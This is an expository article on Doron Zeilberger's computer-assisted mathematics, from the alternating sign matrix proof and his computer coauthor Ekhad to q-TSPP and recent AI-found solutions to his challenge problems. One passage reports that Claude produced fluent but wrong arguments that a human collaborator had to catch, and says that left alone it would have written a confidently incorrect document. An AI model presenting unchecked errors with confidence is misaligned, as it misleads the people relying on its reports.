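A Maple package named ROBBINS accompanied the paper. For example, a reader could type `S15(4):` to test sublemma 1.5 for k = 4. Most of these tests cover only the values tried, so they can expose an error but cannot replace the proof. For a few statements, the package gives a complete proof.

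The paper appeared in 1996 in the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*, in an issue for Foata's sixtieth birthday. Few people probably doubted the formula by then. Bressoud writes that it had to be true, and that mathematicians wanted a proof to understand why. A proof that its readers checked in fragments only partly meets that standard. Zeilberger proposed judging a proof instead by "the extent in which it enlarges our toolbox", and he hoped that someone would find a shorter, more direct proof.

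### Kuperberg's proof from statistical physics

Greg Kuperberg's *Another proof of the alternating sign matrix conjecture*, dated December 10, 1995, followed within months and uses a model that physicists call square ice. The model is a grid with n rows and n columns and an arrow on every edge, arranged so that two arrows enter and two leave each crossing. The arrows on the left and right borders point into the grid, and those at the top and bottom point out of it. Writing 1 at each crossing where both horizontal arrows point in, -1 where both point out, and 0 everywhere else gives an alternating sign matrix, and each such matrix comes from exactly one arrangement of arrows. Along any row, the arrows start out pointing right and end up pointing left. They switch from right to left at each 1 and back to right at each -1, so the signs must alternate.

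Physicists assign a weight to each pattern of arrows at a crossing, multiply the weights within an arrangement, and add up the products over all arrangements. If all the weights are 1, the total is the number of matrices. The weights can also depend on a separate parameter for each row and column. An identity called the Yang–Baxter equation implies that swapping the parameters of two rows leaves the total unchanged, and Izergin and Korepin had used this to write the total as a determinant. Kuperberg needed the parameter values that make all the weights equal, but the formula becomes 0/0 at those values. He moved the parameters slightly apart, evaluated the determinant, and took the limit as they came back together.

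His article fills 12 journal pages. Zeilberger's runs to 50 pages according to his CV, or 84 according to the bibliography of *A new proof of the refined alternating sign matrix theorem*.

On his web page about the paper, Zeilberger maintained that the longer proof was still significant. It establishes that the trapezoids match as well as the triangles, and the Izergin–Korepin formula cannot be used to prove the trapezoid result. He also valued the proof's structure, which let so many people check it at once, and expected the method to be useful elsewhere, especially in statistical mechanics.

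The claim about trapezoids is correct, but Kuperberg's method also gives results that are not in Zeilberger's paper. Suppose each matrix has weight x^k, where k is the number of -1s it contains. The weights for size 3 then add up to 6 + x. Kuperberg proved the formula that Mills, Robbins and Rumsey had conjectured for the total when x = 3, which gives 9 for size 3.

In 1995 Zeilberger was sure that his own method could prove all the variations on the alternating sign matrix conjecture. One of them, the refined conjecture, predicts how many matrices of a given size have the 1 of their first row in a given column. For size 3, the numbers are 2, 3 and 2 for the first, second and third columns. Zeilberger proved the refined conjecture in *Proof of the Refined Alternating Sign Matrix Conjecture* in 1996, but he did it by extending Kuperberg's shorter method.

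### Shalosh B. Ekhad

One of the listed checkers, Shalosh B. Ekhad, was a computer. The name is Hebrew for 3B1, the model number of Zeilberger's first PC, an AT&T machine (*shalosh* means three and *ekhad* means one). He told Gallian that Ekhad has one soul, the software, and many bodies. He replaced the hardware about every three years and copied the programs to the next machine, so the name refers more to a growing collection of his programs than to any single computer.

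Ekhad's name first appeared on papers in 1990. "A very short proof of Dixon's theorem" lists Ekhad as its only author. "A purely verification proof of the first Rogers-Ramanujan identity" also lists Sol Tre, Viggo Kann's computer in Stockholm. A third paper, on an identity of Dougall, is by Ekhad and Zeilberger.

Zeilberger (1993), in *Theorems for a Price*, describes what the computers contributed to the first two. For Dixon's identity, the computer used his algorithms to generate a one-line proof. The Rogers–Ramanujan identity concerns partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum. By the identity, a number has as many partitions into parts that leave remainder 1 or 4 when divided by 5 as it has into parts that differ by at least 2. For example, 6 has three of each: 6, 4+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1+1 of the first kind, and 6, 5+1 and 4+2 of the second. The computers proved an equation between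 two finite sums that depend on a whole number n, and the identity follows when n grows without limit.

Other mathematicians also published with Ekhad, Zeilberger's computer. In 1993 Andrews, Ekhad and Zeilberger published a short proof of Jacobi's formula for the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum of four squares. In 1997 Ekhad and Zeilberger published a proof of "Conway's lost cosmological theorem", about the sequence 1, 11, 21, 1211, ..., in which each term comes from reading out the digits of the one before.

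Zeilberger names Ekhad on the title page to credit the computer's contribution. "Human beings are such ingrates", he told Gallian. He argues that mathematicians increasingly rely on computers to form and test conjectures, yet often omit or understate a computer's crucial contribution in the published paper.

Some colleagues objected that computers cannot be trusted. Zeilberger replied that people are not so trustworthy either, and the gaps in his own proof support him. But an author also answers for mistakes, which Ekhad cannot do, so that responsibility remains with Zeilberger, who wrote the programs. This matters little for a one-line identity, where readers can verify the certificate themselves, but it matters more when they have to rely on a long computation. In the alternating sign matrix proof, Ekhad checked four statements, and people also checked each one. Leon Ehrenpreis and Gian-Carlo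 Rota checked one of them, and one of Zeilberger's young daughters checked each of the other three.

### "Theorems for a Price" and Andrews's reply

*Theorems for a Price* mainly predicts that certainty will become so expensive that mathematicians will often accept less. Zeilberger's model was the WZ method, which turns the proof of an identity into a system of linear equations with coefficients that are formulas in n. Solving such a system can take a very long time, but it is much quicker with a number in place of n. A random system with more equations than unknowns is unlikely to have a solution, so if this one can be solved for several values of n, the identity is almost certainly true. Zeilberger wrote that paying for a full proof would then be a waste of money, unless the identity was known to imply a major open problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

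He imagined the abstract of a paper from about 2100, with the result that the Goldbach conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true with probability larger than 0.99999, and that a budget of 10 billion dollars would be enough to determine its truth with certainty. Other mathematicians could build on such a result as long as they stated its price. A theorem that depended on one statement priced at p and another at q would have a price of p + q. Eventually people would stop keeping track of the prices, and mathematics would become openly non-rigorous.

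The article has no similar rule for adding up doubts, though they also accumulate. A theorem that depends on a thousand statements, each with a 0.00001 chance of being false, could have up to about a one percent chance of failing.

The *Mathematical Intelligencer* reprinted the article in 1994 with a reply by Andrews, "The death of proof? Semi-rigorous mathematics? You've got to be kidding!" Andrews had published with Ekhad and praised the WZ method as a godsend to his own work, but he saw no evidence in it for the future Zeilberger described. He asked for an identity that Zeilberger's computer had discovered, that mattered in mathematics beyond identities, and that was too complicated for the algorithm to prove. He also worried that talk of the death of proof would help people who wanted less proof in schools.

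Zeilberger largely concedes the last of Andrews's three conditions in his article, where he writes that the algorithm succeeded on every "natural" identity then known and that only artificial examples were out of reach. His own conduct also fits the forecast poorly. The alternating sign matrix formula was already a good candidate for a theorem with a price tag, yet he was still repairing its complete proof almost two years after the article appeared.

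Zeilberger has not withdrawn his prediction of a semi-rigorous mathematical culture. On his web page for *Theorems for a price*, he compares semi-rigorous mathematicians to Hasidic Jews, whom the eighteenth-century religious mainstream condemned as heretics and who now count as ultra-orthodox. Silvia De Toffoli answered him again in *Proofs for a price* (2024), predicting an "ultra-rigorous" culture instead. She argues that ordinary proofs do not guarantee certainty either, because people make mistakes in checking them, and that software for verifying proofs could help. Zeilberger replied that she was "unfortunately" right about tomorrow, but he still hoped to be right about the day after.

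## Experimental mathematics at Rutgers

Zeilberger moved to Rutgers in 2001, and experimental mathematics has been his main subject there. The term usually means using a computer to look for patterns, which people then try to prove, but Zeilberger wants the computer to prove them too. In 2007 he told Gallian that combinatorics had become mainly a source of examples for this method, and that for the time being the method worked only in narrowly defined areas.

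### Teaching, software and grants

Zeilberger taught a graduate course called Experimental Mathematics in the fall of 2001 and has taught it every spring since 2003. Each student sits at a computer and learns to program in Maple to explore new mathematics. The topic changes every year, partly so that he won't get bored. He thinks that the best way to learn a subject is to teach it, and that teaching it to a computer is better still, because the programmer has to spell out every step. Students can earn a dollar for catching him in a calculation error, and he thinks he once paid ten dollars for a conceptual error.

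He also runs a seminar on experimental mathematics with two of his doctoral students, Lucy Martinez and Aurora Hiveley. The seminar started in 2003 and now meets on Zoom, and anyone can watch the recorded talks online.

In his CV, Zeilberger lists 36 doctoral theses he supervised, 24 of them at Rutgers, including one from 2023 that he still marks as expected. Three more students are working on theirs. Vince Vatter (2005) is now at the University of Florida, Lara Pudwell (2008) went to Valparaiso University in Indiana, and Robert Dougherty-Bliss (2024) went to Dartmouth. Several others went into industry, including Paul Raff (2009), who became a data scientist at Microsoft.

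Zeilberger also defends his students in public. In April 2026 an editor of the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics* rejected a paper by Hiveley without sending it to referees. In *Opinion 195*, Zeilberger (2026) called the paper deep, important and original. The Opinions are numbered essays on his website, and journals are among their most frequent targets.

The website also offers his Maple packages for free. Many of his papers come with their own package, so readers can rerun the computations. He says physicists, computer scientists and engineers use the packages as well as mathematicians.

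The titles of his National Science Foundation grants show how his aims changed. His 1984 grant was called "Proving Identities by Combinatorial Methods", and his 1986 grant was called "Towards a General Theory of Combinatorial Bijections". A bijection is a one-to-one matching between two collections. "Computer-Generated and Computer-Assisted Research in Combinatorics and Special Functions" followed in 1992, and "Automating Combinatorics" in 2004. The last and largest grant, "Rigorous Experimental Mathematics", was worth $392,127 and ran from 2009 to 2015. He turned 65 in 2015 and stopped applying, to give young people a better chance. He believed his informal style had already cost him some funding. When he sent one proposal to the computer science division as well, a panellist replied that it might make a good essay, and the division refused to fund it.

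### Guessing an answer and proving it

Zeilberger's method starts from an "ansatz", a general form for the answer with unknown coefficients. The computer works out enough cases to determine the coefficients, tests the result on further cases, and then looks for a proof.

Suppose we want a formula for 1 + 4 + 9 + ... + n^2. Assume that it is a cubic polynomial in n, which has four unknown coefficients. The sums for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1, 5 and 14. They give four linear equations, with the solution

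p(n) = n(n+1)(2n+1)/6

For n = 4 and 5 this gives 30 and 55, which are correct. These checks are only evidence. For a proof we need p(n) - p(n-1) = n^2 for every n. Both sides are polynomials of degree at most 2, so they agree everywhere if they agree at three points. The four values used to find p already show that they agree at n = 1, 2 and 3, which completes the proof.

In Zeilberger's research the ansatz is more often a recurrence with polynomial coefficients, but the principle is the same. If theory limits what kind of answer is possible, a finite number of checks can prove infinitely many cases.

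*The Challenge of Computing Geode Numbers* (2025), by Tewodros Amdeberhan, Manuel Kauers and Zeilberger, applied the method to numbers that Norman Wildberger and Dean Rubine had introduced earlier that year. Amdeberhan, now at Tulane University, wrote his thesis with Zeilberger at Temple in 1997. Kauers works in Linz, Austria.

The Geode numbers come from cutting up polygons along diagonals that do not cross. There are 2 ways to cut a quadrilateral into two triangles, 5 ways to cut a pentagon into a triangle and a quadrilateral, and 3 ways to cut a hexagon into two quadrilaterals. Using these counts as coefficients gives

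2t^2 + 5tu + 3u^2 = (t + u)(2t + 3u)

Wildberger and Rubine proved that the sum of the variables, here t + u, always divides such a polynomial. The coefficients of the quotient, here 2 and 3, are Geode numbers. Allowing pentagons as pieces adds a third variable, hexagons a fourth, and so on.

There is a simple formula for two variables but none for three, so Amdeberhan and his coauthors guessed recurrences for three variables from computed values and then proved them. One of these covers the "diagonal" numbers, in which every variable has the same exponent. Its coefficients involve polynomials of degree 35, yet it produces the 1000th diagonal number, which has 3,910 digits, in 0.231 seconds. Computing that number directly from the definition would be infeasible. For four variables, they knew that a recurrence existed but could not find it. Zeilberger pledged 100 dollars to the On-Line Encyclopedia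 of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a free reference database, in honour of the first person to compute the 1000th diagonal number for four variables, and 200 dollars for five.

### The q-TSPP theorem

The best-known result of this method at Rutgers is about plane partitions, or stacks of cubes in a corner. A plane partition is totally symmetric (a TSPP) if swapping any two axes leaves the stack unchanged. If such a stack has a cube at (1,1,2), it must also have cubes at (1,2,1) and (2,1,1). Cubes linked in this way form an orbit of one, three or six cubes.

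Around 1983 Andrews and David Robbins independently conjectured a formula that counts these stacks by their number of orbits. Take every totally symmetric stack that fits into an n by n by n box, write down q raised to its number of orbits, and add up the results. According to the formula, the total is the product of

(1 - q^(i+j+k-1)) / (1 - q^(i+j+k-2))

over all whole numbers i ≤ j ≤ k from 1 to n. For n = 2 there are four factors, and most of their numerators and denominators cancel. What remains is (1 - q^5)/(1 - q) = 1 + q + q^2 + q^3 + q^4. There are indeed five stacks, with 0, 1, 4, 7 and 8 cubes, and they have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 orbits.

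The q-TSPP conjecture of George Andrews and David Robbins was the last open conjecture on a list of problems about symmetric plane partitions. John Stembridge proved the case q = 1, which only counts the partitions, in 1995. Koutschan, Kauers and Zeilberger (2010) proved the full conjecture with an enormous computation in *Proof of George Andrews's and David Robbins's q-TSPP conjecture*, which appeared in print in 2011.

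They started from a result of Soichi Okada. For each n, he had defined an n by n table and shown that the conjecture holds if the table's determinant is always the square of the product above. For n = 2 and q = 1, the rows of the table are (4, 3) and (1, 7), so the determinant is 4·7 - 3·1 = 25, the square of 5.

To handle every n at once, they compared each determinant with the one before. They multiplied each column of the table by a number, with 1 for the last column, so that every row except the last adds up to zero. In the example the multipliers are -3/4 and 1, since 4·(-3/4) + 3 = 0. The last row then adds up to -3/4 + 7 = 25/4, which is the new determinant divided by the previous one, 4. If this ratio always matches the ratio given by the formula, every determinant matches the formula too.

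Nobody had a general formula for the multipliers, so the computer had to guess a description of them:

1. It calculated the multipliers at a few hundred positions and fitted recurrences to them. The result was a system of three recurrences that took up about 30 megabytes.
2. Koutschan and his coauthors then forgot where the recurrences came from, and defined a new set of numbers by the recurrences and their starting values.
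3. They proved that these numbers have the required properties: the last one is 1, every row except the last adds up to zero, and the last row gives the right ratio. The first two properties have only one solution, so the guessed numbers must be the true multipliers.

They used creative telescoping, the technique behind Zeilberger's algorithm, to find a recurrence for each sum in step 3. A finite number of checks then completed the argument. They needed to check only the cases n = 1 to 12 for the last row.

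The WZ certificates from 1990 could fit on one line, but those in the proof by Koutschan and colleagues take up as much as 7 gigabytes, or more than a million printed pages. Even checking them requires patience and programming skill. Koutschan and colleagues concede that a short, elegant proof may exist, but think it just as possible that there is none.

*A Proof of George Andrews' and Dave Robbins' q-TSPP Conjecture* (Kauers, Koutschan and Zeilberger, 2008) gave an earlier version of the argument, "modulo a finite amount of routine calculations". Zeilberger believed that near-certainty should be enough, but on his web page for the finished proof (Zeilberger, 2010) he complained that this semi-rigorous version "failed to impress anyone". The missing calculations seemed likely to take fifty years on a future computer, until Christoph Koutschan reduced them to a couple of weeks on an ordinary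 one.

Koutschan had already used the method to give a new proof of Stembridge's theorem. In *Eliminating Human Insight* (2009), he called the proof completely algorithmic and credited Zeilberger with the idea of applying the method to these stacks. But Zeilberger wrote that the harder case had required "brilliant human insight" from Koutschan.

The American Mathematical Society gave all three its 2016 David P. Robbins Prize, which is named after a co-inventor of the conjecture and honors papers with a significant experimental component. The citation described their paper as "a tour de force of experimental mathematics" (AMS, 2015). Zeilberger had already received the 2004 Euler Medal of the Institute of Combinatorics and its Applications, for "outstanding contributions to combinatorics".

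### AI and the posed challenges

Zeilberger has pledged OEIS donations for solutions to many other problems, and for years the solvers were people. For example, *Some Deep and Original Questions about the "critical exponents" of Generalized Ballot Sequences* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2021) posed some questions about ballot sequences, and Michael Wallner settled the three-dimensional case soon afterward, in April 2021. Zeilberger had made the donation by the end of May.

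Between June and August 2026, Jaideep Sai Padhi of Purdue University worked through the collection with Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) reports five solutions and partial results on two more problems. Padhi's training in mathematics consisted of one university course in multivariable calculus.

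One of the five problems concerns Chomp, a game played on a rectangular bar of chocolate. A player picks a square and eats it together with everything below it and to its right. The player who eats the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. The first player can always win on a bar with more than one square. If eating only the bottom right square is not a winning move, the opponent must have a winning reply, and the first player could have made that move at the start. This argument does not identify the winning move, and there may be more than one. Ekhad and Zeilberger had offered 100 dollars for a bar with at least three winning first moves. Padhi and Claude found one with 10 rows and 42 columns.

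They also proved that a square bar always has an odd number of winning first moves. One is to take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one. This leaves a row and a column of equal length, so the first player can copy each of the opponent's moves in the other arm. The other winning moves come in pairs that mirror each other across the diagonal.

The remaining solutions include the five-variable Geode challenge and a question about permutations from Zeilberger and George Spahn, another of his former students. One partial result concerns an explicit recurrence for a permutation count. The recurrence is known to exist, but finding it by the method they tried would require solving for roughly 70,000 unknowns.

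Padhi says that Claude supplied the mathematical ideas, the proofs and the code, while he chose the problems, ran the computations, decided when to give up on an approach, and looked for errors. He found many, and they were hard to spot because wrong arguments were as fluent as right ones. In one case, a pattern that held for the first five values failed at the sixth. He thinks that Claude, left alone, would have produced "a confident and substantially incorrect document".

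Zeilberger reported another solution on October 3, 2026. *Statistical Analysis of Hairpins and BasePairs in RNA Secondary Structures* (Bu, Kauers and Zeilberger, 2026) had studied the ways a strand of RNA can fold back on itself, and left a conjecture about the asymptotic behaviour for very long strands. In a note on the paper's web page, Zeilberger said that Claude, "assisted and checked by Brian Sheppard", had proved it. He credited the machine, as he had with Ekhad, but this time he described the human as the assistant. He promised a donation in honour of Claude and Sheppard.

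### Predictions about computers

In 2007 Gallian asked Zeilberger whether he had an almost evangelical faith that computers would make the old way of doing mathematics obsolete. He said yes, but added that people who knew him well did not take him too seriously. He explained his tactics with a case from the Talmud in which two people dispute a garment. If both claim all of it, each gets half. If one claims all and the other claims half, the second gets a quarter. "So if you want a half, you have to claim a whole," he said, though he admitted that overstatement could also put people off.

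His later forecasts sound less like bargaining. *Opinions of Doron Zeilberger* (Zeilberger, 2025) lists a March 2016 essay titled "Tic-Tac-Toe, Checkers, Chess, Go, and next is MATHEMATICS!" In the interview with Mansour, published in November 2020, he said that in fifty years computers would not need mathematicians, and that until then it was fun to act as their "coaches".

By June 2026 Zeilberger had shortened the fifty years to "very soon". He was responding to a *New York Times* article about the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which had more than 3,700 signatories by September, according to *Diversity of EML-type operators* (2026). In *Opinion 196*, Zeilberger (2026) predicted that people would do mathematics only for fun, except for about fifty "grandmasters" who would compete in tournaments, as in chess. He did not seem to mourn the profession, and hoped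 its snobbery would disappear with it. His own plans, which Zeilberger (2026) had set out three months earlier in *Five-Year Plan*, were to keep writing software, supervising students and running the seminar.

Zeilberger deserves some credit for the general direction. Leslie Ann Goldberg, an Oxford computer scientist, writes in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that she did not predict that AI would solve major mathematical problems, and did not believe it until she saw it herself at the end of July 2026. She calls the result an existential crisis and worries that it will leave no room for young mathematicians.

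Zeilberger was less accurate about how progress would come. He had expected it from algebraic algorithms that, like his own, were designed for particular kinds of problem. Language models such as Claude are general-purpose systems, and they write proofs in the traditional style that he hoped computers would abandon. He objects to this use of them in *Opinion 196*. He still believes, as he did in "Theorems for a Price", that deep mathematical truths will only ever be known with high probability.

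### Lean and the Riemann hypothesis

For the same reason, Zeilberger rejects proof assistants, programs such as Lean and Coq that check every step of a proof the user has written in a formal language against the rules of logic. In the titles of two of his Opinions, he called formal proofs a waste of the computer's time (2009) and the use of such software in research "a Step in the Wrong Direction" (2022). In another 2022 title, he called Jeremy Avigad, a logician and prominent supporter of proof assistants, a "human-supremacist" who had got the value of conceptual pure mathematics backwards.

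Supporters of Lean value it for collaboration as well as certainty. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop that formalised a proof of the prime number theorem, a classical result on how often primes occur. The theorem was not in doubt, but the intermediate results went into a shared library that others can build on. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, thinks mathematicians most like being able to work with strangers, which is possible because the software checks each contribution.

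AI has strengthened the case for checking proofs. The Scientific American opinion article *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* argues that people should demand formally verifiable proofs from AI whenever accuracy matters. Padhi's experience with fluent errors supports this view. Most theorems have nothing like a WZ certificate, but a Lean proof can serve the same purpose.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, was a test of these views. In 2020 Zeilberger told Mansour that it was "obviously true", that he had worked on it for years without success, and that he would like to see a computer-generated or computer-assisted proof in the next ten to twenty years. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof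 he had found with Claude.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

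The proof Zeilberger had hoped for came early, and in a format he had spent years arguing against. It also fits poorly with his claim that deep results will only ever be probable. He could reply, as he wrote in *Opinion 196*, that anything a computer can fully prove is trivial "in the eyes of God", but on that definition no proof could count against him. His complaint that formal proofs have little to do with understanding is stronger. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".
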